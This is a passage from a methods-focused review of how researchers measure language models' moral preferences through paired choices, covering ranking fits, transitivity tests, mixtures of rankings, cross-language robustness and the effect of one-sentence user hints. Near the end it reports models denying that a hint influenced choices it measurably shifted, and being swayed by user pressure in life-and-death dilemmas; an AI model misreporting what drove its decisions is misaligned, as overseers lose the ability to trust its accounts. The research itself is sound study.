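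The acts come from five areas of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each area, Zhang and colleagues randomly drew one extreme virtue, one minor virtue, one minor wrong and one extreme wrong. These twenty acts make 190 pairs, and leaving out the 30 pairs within a single area gives 160 people with two acts each. Each model made 1,200 choices between these people, with each person appearing fifteen times. Across all models, these choices and the 17,134 about single acts total 29,134. Each model chose the option listed first in 48 to 55 per cent of its choices between two-act people, so position bias was small.

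For each model they then fitted a straight line:

rating of the person = β × (rating of act 1 + rating of act 2) + α

On average, the sum explained 73 per cent of the variance in the ratings of the 160 people, ranging from 56 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80 per cent for Qwen3.5-Flash. The slope β averaged 0.86 and was below 1 for every model, so people's ratings were closer together than the sums.

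A slope below 1 could come from the rating procedure, so Zhang and colleagues ran the whole procedure on a simulated judge that always chose the person with the higher sum. This judge's true slope is 1, and the procedure estimated it at 0.97 on average. Correcting each model's slope for this shortfall raised the average only to 0.89, so most of the compression comes from the models' choices.

The models depart most clearly from adding when an act is extreme. Twenty of the 160 people combine an extreme virtue with a minor wrong, and ten combine two minor virtues. The average sums of the two groups are almost equal, 2119.0 and 2120.1, so models that only added would rate the groups about the same. The group with the extreme virtue was rated 35 Elo points higher on average, with a 95 per cent interval from 24.5 to 43.0, and was rated higher by all ten models.

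This result held in every check. Replacing the straight line with a flexible curve gave 35.4 points, comparing only people whose sums lay within 20 points of each other gave 40.1, and grouping the acts by the median grade of three human raters gave 36.9. The choice of acts still limits the result, because only one story represents each area and level. The minor virtue for sanctity, for example, is a health worker who volunteers to treat infectious patients in a deadly epidemic, which many readers would call extreme. The intervals reflect noise in the choices, not how the result would vary with other stories.

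Over all 229 acts, authority was the highest-rated area in eight of the ten models. Among the twenty acts used for the people described by two acts, authority was usually last and care was first. A claim that these models value authority most therefore depends heavily on which acts represent authority.

On the Elo scale, a lead of 35 points means winning 55 per cent of the time. Ratings that start equal stay close together after only fifteen comparisons, so the actual choices may be more lopsided than this. Even so, the lead is small compared with the difference between a hero and a criminal. Adding up act ratings will sort people into roughly the right order, but will tend to rank those with one outstanding virtue too low. Giving the most extreme act extra weight could correct this.

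People agree less about such cases. Zhang and colleagues asked 25 participants about ten selected pairs. When one person's sum was much higher, participants chose the person the models rated higher 91 per cent of the time. In five pairs that set an extreme virtue and a minor wrong against two minor virtues, that share fell to 62 per cent (interval 49 to 76), although all ten models rated the same person higher every time. The extra weight that language models give to extremes is therefore not simply a copy of a human consensus.

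The test also can't show whether models add or average the ratings of a character's acts, because every character has exactly two. The difference matters for predicting choices between characters with different numbers of attributes. Suppose a rescue rates 1200 and returning a wallet rates 1060. If models add, they would prefer someone who did both to someone who only made the rescue, because another good act raises the total. If they average, they would prefer the one who only made the rescue, because the two acts average 1130, which is less than 1200. Comparing characters with one act against characters with two would show which prediction is right.

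The 73 per cent is a share of variance, not the share of choices predicted correctly. If the sums and the ratings were normally distributed with the average correlation of 0.854, the sums would put two random people in the same order as the ratings about 83 per cent of the time. Accuracy on actual choices could be lower, because the ratings themselves don't match every choice.

The variance explained also depends on which people are in the set. The 160 people include child abusers and people who risked their lives for strangers, and these extremes make up much of the variance that the sum explains. Among people with similar sums, the sum would explain far less. Noise also lowers the figure, so with fifteen comparisons per person, even a perfectly additive judge would not reach 100 per cent. The simulated judge could be used to estimate how much of the unexplained 27 per cent comes from noise,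 but Zhang and colleagues report only the slope for that judge.

Finally, they fitted the line to all 160 people, so the 73 per cent is not a held-out result. Overfitting is a minor worry, because only two numbers are fitted per model and the act ratings come from separate choices. A researcher could run a proper test by predicting, for each of the 1,200 choices between two-act people, that the person with the higher sum wins, and counting how often this is right. No choice about a two-act person went into the act ratings, so all of these choices are held out.

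### Who gets the kidney

Organ allocation is well suited to studying trade-offs because age, habits and family can favour different patients. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models 14 choices from an earlier study of people, each between two patients. Each patient had an age, a number of alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis and a number of dependants. The patients differed in one attribute in nine of the choices and in several attributes in the other five. The models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, answered the whole series 60 times at temperature 1.

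Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, preferred patients with fewer dependants, the reverse of the human majority. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models preferred the patient with more dependants when nothing else differed, but their choices no longer matched people's when age or drinking also differed. Testing one attribute at a time would have shown those three models agreeing with people and missed the disagreement about how much dependants count.

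Dickerson and colleagues' next experiment crossed two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month and five a day) and two states of health (no other major problem and skin cancer in remission). The win rates of the eight resulting patients give an order of priority. They conclude that the models differ systematically from people in how they combine competing considerations.

Such an order can come from a rigid rule, for instance that the younger patient always gets the kidney and drinking matters only between patients of the same age. Eight patients are too few to tell that rule from adding up weights. Weights of 4 for youth, 2 for rarely drinking and 1 for good health produce the same order, and so do weights of 100, 2 and 1. The order therefore sets only a minimum for how much age counts relative to drinking. Finer steps, such as smaller age gaps, separate the two explanations.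 Between a heavy drinker of 49 and a light drinker of 50, the rigid rule still picks the younger patient, while a model that weighs the attributes will usually pick the light drinker.

The models' answers were also far more uniform than people's. People chose the patient whom the majority had passed over in 17.3 per cent of their answers, while the models' rates ranged from 0.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dickerson and colleagues argue that a model which always gives the same answer hides real disagreement among people. This is a fair warning about using a model to stand in for a population. The figures are less fair as a comparison between a model and an individual person, because many people answered once each while each model answered 60 times, and one person answering the same question 60 times might be just as uniform.

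The difference in indecision is harder to dismiss. When Dickerson and colleagues added a third option, such as flipping a coin, people used it but the models rarely did. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions made the models express more indecision and brought their choices closer to people's, although the models and people were still undecided in somewhat different cases. If a model chooses between nearly equal patients without expressing indecision, its choices will produce weights that look precise. A useful check is to describe two patients identically and offer a coin flip. If the model still picks a patient, then picking one over the coin flip in other cases is little evidence of a firm preference.

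### Recovering preferences that are known in advance

Nobody knows a language model's true weights, so a fit can't be checked against them. A researcher can, however, invent a chooser whose weights are known and test whether the procedure finds them. The simulated judge of Zhang and colleagues did this for a single slope. For the invented weights on age, caring and convictions, it works as follows:

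1. Compute the probability of each choice from the weights, using the same pairs and the same number of repeats as in the real measurement.
2. Draw simulated choices at random with those probabilities.
3. Fit the attribute model to these choices and compare the fitted weights with the true ones.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times to see how far the fitted weights stray.

The simulation tests the design and the fit without any language model. For example, if all the convicts in a set are young, the weights for age and conviction will vary widely from run to run.

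A more ambitious test is to instruct a language model to have certain preferences. For *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) wrote 24 personas describing how much the model should care about its own earnings, a partner's earnings, inequality between the two and the environment. Twenty-three of the personas had defined targets for these preferences. Three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, then played three economic games and answered 15 sets of questions (ten established instruments and five new ones) about dividing money or supporting environmental causes. Abels and colleagues fitted weights to the choices in each setting and compared them with the targets.

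The estimates followed the targets quite well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the question sets. Much of this correlation comes from extreme personas. Models told to avoid or seek inequality above all else had average estimated weights of 0.98 and −0.99 in the games, against targets of 1 and −1. Intermediate personas were much harder to tell apart. Those meant to put a third or a half of their weight on earnings had average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48 in the games. A researcher could trust such a fit to identify a model's strongest preference, but not to measure a moderate trade-off.

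Some extreme targets failed too. A persona that should care only about the environment got a weight of 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss and 0.42 in a game about a shared resource. In the resource game, taking less can both protect the stock and raise a player's own earnings, so some choices fit either motive. Choices between the doctors and clerks had the same problem because their ages matched their jobs.

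An estimate can miss its target because the fit is wrong, because the model didn't follow its instructions, or because the instructions didn't express the intended weight. "Equal consideration", for example, does not obviously mean a weight of one half. The simulation helps to separate these explanations. If the fit gives clearly different estimates for simulated players with weights of a third and a half in the same games, the problem is with the model or the wording.

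These were games about money and the environment, so their correlations are weak evidence of how well a fit would recover weights from dilemmas between characters. The same test is easy to set up for such dilemmas. The researcher tells the model to treat caring for a dependant as worth 50 years of age and a conviction as a loss of 75 years, runs the usual pairs, and fits the weights. The ratios should be near 50 and 75. If the fit gives those ratios for the simulated chooser but 20 and 200 for the instructed model, either the model can't apply a stated trade-off reliably or the instruction needs rewriting.

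## When no single ranking fits the choices

Character scores and attribute weights both place the characters along a single line. Some sets of choices don't fit on a line, even if each answer on its own follows a consistent ranking. Suppose a model draws on three rankings of the characters A, B and C, using each in a third of its answers:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

A comes before B in two of these rankings, B before C in two, and C before A in two. The model therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. Majorities in an election can form the same kind of cycle, even when each voter's opinions are consistent. Chawla and colleagues trace this observation to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century.

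A Bradley–Terry fit to the first two pairs gives odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C. Multiplying these odds gives a prediction that the language model will choose A over C 80 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 33 per cent. Adding the third pair to the fit doesn't help, because each character then wins half of its comparisons and all three get the same score. The language model would look indifferent, although each of its answers followed a definite ranking.

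### Testing for a single ranking

Cycles can also come from chance, as they did with the coin tosses, so a test has to show more inconsistency than a single noisy ranking would produce.

Chawla and colleagues use a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two figures:

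p(A over C) ≥ max[ p(A over B), p(B over C) ].

Bradley–Terry probabilities always meet this condition, because the gap between the scores of A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. The condition is stricter than a ban on cycles. If the model saves the nurse over the shop owner 80 per cent of the time, the shop owner over the burglar 80 per cent and the nurse over the burglar 70 per cent, there is no cycle, but the condition is not met because the last figure should be at least 80 per cent.

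They applied the test to seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and pooled each model's choices among the fifty characters over the four wordings and both orders. The test works like this:

1. Order the characters by their average win rates.
2. For every three characters in that order, compute how far the third probability falls short of the condition, counting zero if it doesn't. Average this shortfall over all 19,600 triples.
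3. Fit a curve that predicts each pair's probability from the difference between the two win rates. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls, so it stands for a single ranking with almost any kind of noise.
4. Simulate 1,000 sets of choices from the curve, with as many answers per pair as the real data, and compute the average shortfall in each.

Noise around a single ranking is a poor explanation if almost none of the simulated shortfalls is as large as the real one. This was the case for nearly every combination of model and task, including three tasks unrelated to ethics. In one violation, GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

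Chawla and colleagues then repeated the test separately for each wording and order, to check that pooling different prompts had not caused the inconsistency. The shortfall was still larger than expected in every case. In the Moral Machine dilemmas, the typical excess ranged from 2.6 percentage points per triple for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B.

This check is weaker than it looks, because fixing the order keeps position bias constant but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model has one ranking, with scores of 1.2 for a teacher, 0.7 for a nurse and 0 for a clerk, and adds 1 to the score of whichever character is listed first. The researcher always lists the clerk before the other two, and the nurse before the teacher. The model then saves the nurse over the teacher 62 per cent of the time, the teacher over the clerk 55 per cent, and the clerk over the nurse 57 per cent. These choices form a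 cycle even though the model has a single ranking. Averaging the results from both orders removes the cycle.

The pooled test includes both orders in equal numbers, so a constant position bias can't explain its result. But it also mixes four wordings, so differences between wordings could explain it. Testing each wording separately, with the two orders averaged, would rule out both explanations. Both existing versions of the test reject a single ranking, so the conclusion is probably right for most of these models.

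The result also does not rule out every noisy single ranking. The condition holds when every character's value fluctuates to the same degree, but the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used gives each character its own σ, the size of that fluctuation. For example, a nurse might have a mean value of 2 and a teacher 0, each with a σ of 1, and a retired fisherman −1 with a σ of 4. The language model would then choose the nurse over the teacher 92 per cent of the time, the teacher over the fisherman 60 per cent, and the nurse over the fisherman 77 per cent. The condition requires that last figure to be at least 92 per cent, so it fails by 15 points, even though one set of scores describes all three characters and correctly predicts the majority choice in each pair. Chawla and colleagues did not test the Thurstonian model.

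A ranking that fails the test can therefore still be useful. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, split a set of preferences into a linear part, which follows a ranking, and a cyclic part. Cycles appear only when the cyclic part dominates. The same split works on the log-odds in the example where the model favours the nurse over the shop owner 80 per cent of the time, the shop owner over the burglar 80 per cent, and the nurse over the burglar 70 per cent. The linear part puts neighbours about 0.74 apart, and so the nurse and the burglar about 1.49 apart. The cyclic part adds 0.64 to each gap between neighbours and subtracts 0.64 from the gap between the nurse and the burglar, which leaves 0.85. Because that gap is still positive, the ranking predicts the right favourite in all three pairs and gets only the percentages wrong.

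### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model resembles a parliament. It learned from millions of writers with incompatible values, and later from many people who rated its answers, so each answer may come from one of several rankings. They turn this idea into a formula:

P(i beats j) = Σₖ πₖ × [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)) ]

Each component k is a Bradley–Terry ranking in which character i has the score θᵢₖ. The weight πₖ is the share of answers that come from component k, and αₖ is the chance that such an answer is a 50/50 random choice. The program can use up to five components, and its prior favours solutions with few components.

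The effective number of components, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), summarises the weights πₖ in one number. It is 1 if a single component has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. The mixture was also fitted to human votes from the Moral Machine, giving three components with weights of 59, 26 and 15 per cent and an effective number of 2.57.

| Who chose | Effective number of components, Moral Machine |
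|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B (unreliable fit) | 2.81 |
| People | 2.57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 |

In the largest component of the human votes, children and pregnant women rank above executives and criminals. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles this component, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The 26 per cent component is roughly the reverse, with doctors, executives and people who cross legally ranked high. The third has no clear relation to Gemma's ranking. A single ranking fitted to the human votes would have missed the minority that favours high-status characters.

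Gemma 4 31B is the hardest model to explain with the theory. Its choices fail the test for a single ranking in every wording and order, yet the fitted mixture has only one component. Something other than several rankings must explain its inconsistency, perhaps position bias or characters whose values fluctuate to different degrees. The same explanation could account for part of the inconsistency in the other models.

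More than one component can also reflect confusion rather than more than one set of values. Chawla and colleagues used the same procedure to ask models which of two American cities has more people, a question with a right answer. OLMo 3 7B got an effective number of 4.86. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest city, third in two of its components and forty-first in its main one. They call this structured confusion. A moral ranking could be confused in the same way. Under one of its components, Gemma 3 12B saves pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller, which is hard to match to any ethical view people hold.

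### Does the mixture predict better?

A mixture of five components has about five times as many scores as a single ranking, so it will nearly always fit the data better. Chawla and colleagues therefore used their five-fold test on held-out pairs to compare the mixture with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit and with a single ranking that allows for coin tosses. The mixture matched or beat both in most combinations of model and task. The gains were largest in the Moral Machine dilemmas and a task about the half-lives of isotopes. They were small or absent in tasks about city populations and which of two jokes is funnier.

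The paper attributes the pattern to the populations and jokes data being close to a single component. Its own results contradict this, since the effective number of components was above 2 for four of the seven models on populations and above 1.6 for five on jokes. A high effective number is therefore not a reliable sign that a mixture will improve the predictions. The comparison also leaves out a strong alternative, a Thurstonian fit with a separate σ for each character. This fit needs only about twice as many parameters as a single ranking and, like a mixture, can violate strong stochastic transitivity.

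Different mixtures can produce the same choices, so even a real improvement in prediction doesn't show that the components exist as separate rankings. For example, if a model uses some ranking in half of its answers and the reverse in the other half, every pair splits evenly, whatever the ranking was. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies mixtures of two Bradley–Terry rankings and defines recoverability in a way that allows for exceptional cases like this one. Connected comparisons and a fixed zero point are enough to determine a single ranking, but mixtures raise further problems, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026).

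Chawla and colleagues checked their program on simulated choices from known mixtures. With one ranking, it recovered the scores almost perfectly. With five, it got the order of the scores roughly right but was less accurate for components with little weight. It failed with many similar components or when most answers were random. They say it works for up to four components, though the simulations they describe used one, two, three or five. DeepSeek-R1 14B's 4.89 is in the range where the program is less reliable, and is so close to the maximum of five that the limit may have determined it.

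They acknowledge that correlated noise could produce the same pattern as several rankings. For example, if a model sometimes gives more weight to wealth, the values of all the rich characters rise together in those answers. They also note that no evidence besides the choices confirms the components, and suggest looking at the models' written reasoning or internal activations.

If a model reasons before it answers, its reasoning provides a fairly direct check on whether the components are real. A reader who can't see the final choices sorts the answers by whether the reasoning appeals to vulnerability or to status. If the components are real, the two groups should give different rankings, and each group should be less inconsistent than the pooled data. Asking a model several dilemmas in the same conversation is a weaker check, because the earlier answers stay in its context and may make later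 answers more consistent with them.

### A stricter test on moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* tests moral choices using pairs of violations of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. In one pair, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats and a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike. With reasoning off, the researchers asked GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick which violation was worse, and read the probabilities of the two answers directly.

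Seven principles make 21 pairs, so each set of results contains 21 probabilities. Each model has twelve sets, one for each combination of severity level and order. The test has three conditions. A set meets the weak condition if there is a ranking that the model follows at least half the time in every pair, and the decisive condition if the model follows it at least 90 per cent of the time in every pair. A set meets the mixture condition if some combination of rankings, in any proportions, could have produced its probabilities.

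| Model | Weak: one ranking, 50% | Decisive: one ranking, 90% | Any mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Choices were more consistent in an earlier test. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) found that ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 generally made transitive choices in experiments designed for people. Violations occurred only in versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

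The mixture condition is worth knowing because part of it is easy to check by hand. For any three options, a mixture of rankings must satisfy

p(A over B) + p(B over C) − p(A over C) ≤ 1.

*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* notes that this inequality, together with the ordinary rules of probability, is a complete test for up to five options. With seven, the researchers had to search for a suitable combination of all 5,040 possible rankings. The three rankings at the start of this section give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so they produce as strong a cycle as any mixture can. No mixture of rankings can explain a cycle whose three majorities average more than two thirds.

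Bradley–Terry probabilities and mixtures of them always satisfy the mixture condition, so a set that fails it can't exactly match the formula of Chawla and colleagues. Both studies find that one firm ranking rarely describes the choices exactly, but they differ on what describes them better. Chawla and colleagues find that several rankings usually predict at least as well as one, while *Do large language models rank moral values?* finds more sets that fit one loose ranking than sets that fit any mixture.

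Much of this disagreement arises because small deviations are enough to fail the mixture condition. A model that picks A over B in 99 per cent of cases, B over C in 99 per cent and A over C in 97 per cent has a clear ranking, but it fails because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 is 1.01, which is above the limit of 1. At least three of the eight sets that passed the decisive condition failed the mixture condition, even though the model's ranking in those sets was clear. A mixture of rankings can still predict held-out pairs well when the choices narrowly fail this condition.

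Position bias affects the results too, because the researchers tested the two orders separately. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, reversing the order changed the ranking or the violations. At the fourth level of severity, Grok's choices ranked harm to the body as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. A constant bias towards one position can break a ranking, as it did with the teacher, the nurse and the clerk, or create one. For example, if a program always lists options alphabetically and the model always answers "1", the choices fit an alphabetical ranking perfectly.

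When the researchers averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the mixture conditions. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. The researchers call this ranking an artifact, because averaging can never turn a pass on the mixture condition into a fail but can easily turn a fail into a pass. Gemini, for example, failed the mixture condition in all twelve sets but passed it on the average.

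The researchers are right to warn against averaging across the six levels of severity, which contain different stories. But averaging the two answer orders removes a known bias. The researchers have published all sixty sets of probabilities, so anyone can average only the orders and count how many of the thirty resulting sets pass. Until somebody does, it is hard to say how much of the disorder comes from the models' moral judgments and how much from the position of the answers.

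### What one score means when rankings are mixed

Researchers often fit a single ranking anyway, and the result has a definite meaning. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study choices that depend on a hidden context, meaning anything that affects the choice but is missing from the data used in the fit, such as the person who answered, the criterion they applied or, in a language model, the component behind an answer. They prove that Bradley–Terry scores agree with average win rates whatever the hidden contexts are, provided every pair comes up equally often.

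That ranking can contradict the model's direct choices. Suppose a model protects the vulnerable in 60 per cent of its answers, ranking a child first, a doctor second and an executive third. In the other 40 per cent it protects people with high status, ranking the doctor first, the executive second and the child third.

| | Against the child | Against the doctor | Against the executive | Average win rate |
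|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Doctor | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Executive | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The model saves the child 60 per cent of the time against either the doctor or the executive, but the doctor gets the highest score. Without the executive in the set, the child would come first. Saying that "the model ranks doctors above children" would fit the scores, even though the model chooses the child more often when the choice is between the two.

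The result also depends on how often the researcher asks about each pair. If ten times as many questions concern the child and the doctor as either of the other pairs, the Bradley–Terry fit puts the child first. When a single ranking produces all the choices, asking about some pairs more often makes their scores more precise and doesn't change the true order. With mixed rankings, it can change the order, which is another reason for caution with adaptive selection. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of a robot pushing a cube in which some outcomes were drawn for comparison more often than others. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry order differed from the order of average win rates in 107 of 153 conditions.

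The scores also don't show how much the model values a character on average across the contexts. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company whose chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would slightly rather not read about grants for poorer students, while a minority needs that information badly. The comparisons record only which answer each customer preferred, so the majority's mild preference wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in general no method can recover the average strength of preference from such choices alone, even with unlimited data. Win rates and average strength are guaranteed to rank the options the same way if the hidden context shifts every option's value independently and to the same degree. That condition is unlikely to hold when the contexts are different moral outlooks.

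### One ranking, several or none

Before fitting a mixture, the researcher should check whether the rankings differ by a recorded condition, such as the wording, the order or the reasoning setting. If two wordings give clearly different rankings, reporting both is more informative than fitting a mixture, in which the grouping of answers has to be estimated.

The next step is to count the cycles. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* proposes reporting an "intransitivity ratio" to measure the quality of any ranking derived from pairs. The ratio needs a baseline, since characters with similar scores form cycles by chance. Simulating choices from the fitted scores, with the same number of answers per pair, shows how many cycles to expect by chance. If forty characters form 300 cycles among their 9,880 triples and the simulations average 280, the cycles give little reason to abandon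 a single ranking.

Fitting a separate σ for each character can show where the trouble lies. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose the same formula as a detector of hidden context, and summarise it as the share of the variation in value that the average scores explain:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average σ²).

One test used comparisons of chatbot answers, where some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined without labels to tell them apart. In a set of characters, a large σ for the child and a small one for everybody else would suggest that the model applies more than one standard to children, provided the child's description is clear.

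Held-out pairs and the repeatability ceiling then settle most cases. Suppose the ceiling is 85 per cent of single choices:

| Single ranking | Best mixture | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 84% | One ranking, with its accuracy and the number of cycles |
| 70% | 82% | Several rankings, if they can be reproduced |
| 70% | 71% | No ranking of the whole set |

In the middle case, the researcher should refit the mixture to each half of the answers separately and check whether similar components appear with similar weights. If they don't, the researcher can still use the mixture for prediction, but doesn't have enough evidence to give its components names such as "status-protective".

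When no single ranking fits the choices, the researcher can still publish the percentages for each pair, list the strongest cycles, and report average attribute effects, which don't require the characters to form a ranking. The choices may also fit a partial ranking. If the model consistently saves nurses, teachers and doctors over burglars and murderers, but its choices within each group form cycles, two ranked groups describe its choices better than forty individual ranks.

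## Whether the preferences hold outside the test

A random split takes the test pairs from the same run as the training pairs, so high accuracy shows only that the scores predict other answers in that setting. People who use a language model will phrase things differently from the test, and the model will often be doing a different task, such as writing an article or sorting applications.

To find out how far the scores carry, the researcher can keep them fixed and collect new choices in settings that differ more and more from the original:

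| What changes | Example | What a good result adds |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Whom should the rescuer save?" becomes "Who should get out first?" | The ranking doesn't depend on one sentence |
| Language | The same question in Swahili | The ranking isn't specific to English |
| Role or task | The model chooses while writing a news article | The ranking holds in ordinary use |
| Form of the answer | The model writes freely instead of picking "A" or "B" | The ranking isn't a product of the answer format |
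| Action | The model does something that benefits one of the two | The ranking predicts more than answers to questions |

Researchers who test a model's preferences in a new setting also need to repeat the original test, because some answers may change even when the question stays the same. Suppose the model favours the same character as before in 92 per cent of pairs when the researcher repeats the original question, and in 84 per cent when the researcher changes the wording. The researcher can then attribute only about 8 of the 16 percentage points of disagreement to the new wording, since repeating the question already produces the other 8.

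### New wordings and new languages

In a 2024 study of trolley problems, Jin and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each prompt and gave them to two versions of Llama 3 in fourteen languages. At least four of the five paraphrases produced the same answer in 75.9 per cent of cases, compared with the 37.5 per cent expected from coin tosses. Any two paraphrases agreed on 81 per cent of answers on average, so a ranking that matched every answer to one wording would match only about 81 per cent of the answers to another. The models ran at temperature 0, so the changes came almost entirely from the wording.

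Jin and colleagues also measured how much each of their 19 models' preferences varied across 107 languages. The standard deviation ranged from 14.7 for Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Gemma 2 9B, apparently in percentage points. For Llama 3.1 70B, whose preferences were closest to people's overall, the languages fell into four clusters. In one, which includes Georgian and Filipino, the model gave more weight to animals' lives, while in the other three it always saved the humans. In the cluster that includes Hungarian and Kazakh, it saved the fitter person only about half the time, so it lacked the preference about fitness that it showed in other languages.

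For most models, the distance from human preferences in a language was unrelated to how many people speak it. On a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 2.45 (maximum distance), Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

Some of the variation may come from the translations, which were all produced by Google Translate. If it turned "large man" into "tall man", that error could erase a preference about fitness. Jin and colleagues read a sample of translations in several major languages and had people rate the quality in 44, which leaves most of the languages unchecked. The models are also at least two years old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Even for current models, though, a ranking measured in English probably can't be assumed to hold in another language until somebody repeats the test in that language.

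### One sentence of pressure

Real prompts often contain hints about the answer the user wants. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) measured how such hints affect life-and-death choices. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two groups of one to ten people to save. The groups differed in gender, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. Each model answered with reasoning on and off, and the researchers balanced the order of the groups.

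They asked every question without a hint, with a hint in favour of the first group, and with the same hint in favour of the second. One hint was "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the name of a group. In others, they cited a survey, appealed to the user's happiness, told the model it belonged to one of the groups, or claimed a helpful assistant would favour one. Six of the seven kinds of hint were a single sentence. The seventh consisted of three examples in which the favoured group was saved even though it was smaller.

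On average, a hint changed the share of choices for a group by 15.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 12.6 to 17.9. Repeating the questions without a hint changed it by 1.1 points. Irrelevant sentences with similar grammar didn't explain the effect.

The average hint's effect of 15 points is about enough to outweigh one life. Suppose a model always saves the larger group and picks at random when the groups are equal. If a hint determined the choice in every tie and in every case where the groups differed by one person, the favoured group's share would rise from 50 to 64 per cent, an increase of 14 points.

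The hint is also strong enough to change a ranking. Raising a character's chance of being chosen from 50 to 65 per cent adds 0.62 to the log-odds. If forty characters have scores spread evenly from −2 to 2, a hint that adds 0.62 to one character's score moves that character past about six others.

Hints in opposite directions often had different effects. Among the cases where a model showed no detectable preference without a hint, the effects differed significantly in 44.4 per cent, and in 43.0 per cent after a correction for the number of tests. For example, a model might save men and women equally often without a hint, but save women 70 per cent of the time after a hint for women and men only 55 per cent of the time after the same hint for men. A ranking based on prompts without hints would place the two groups level and not show this difference. With 800 choices per version, a smaller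 difference is also significant, such as one group's share rising from 50 to 60 per cent and the other's from 50 to 68.

Some hints backfired, with 17.7 per cent of the significant effects going against the hint. The share was 26.1 per cent when the hint opposed the model's existing preference and 13.1 per cent when it supported it. GPT-5.2 without reasoning accounted for much of this, as 75 per cent of its significant effects went against the hint. If all ten combinations of model and reasoning setting had equally many significant effects, it would contribute 7.5 of the 17.7 percentage points.

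When a hint to favour one nationality backfires, the model may be following a principle that never comes into play without the hint, rather than being confused. Where Blandfort and colleagues could read the reasoning, the model often mentioned discrimination or fairness before choosing against the hint. On DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday quandaries where the hints named values instead of groups, only 0.2 per cent of significant effects went against the hint.

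The researchers then asked the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had worked. In 78 per cent of the backfire trials they checked, the model correctly identified the hint and denied that it had affected the choice. Blandfort and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency between what models report and what they do. That is right for a group of trials, but many of the individual denials could be true. If a hint favouring the old reduces how often the model saves them from 50 to 35 per cent, the model saves the young in 65 trials out of 100. It would have saved the young in 50 of those trials without the hint, so only the denials in the other 15 would be false.

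Reasoning reduced the effect of hints based on user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by about 65 per cent, but it more than tripled the effect of the three examples. The models often treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule and produced justifications for following it. Anyone who measures preferences should therefore keep sample answers out of the prompt, even those meant only to show the format.

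### The same question inside a task

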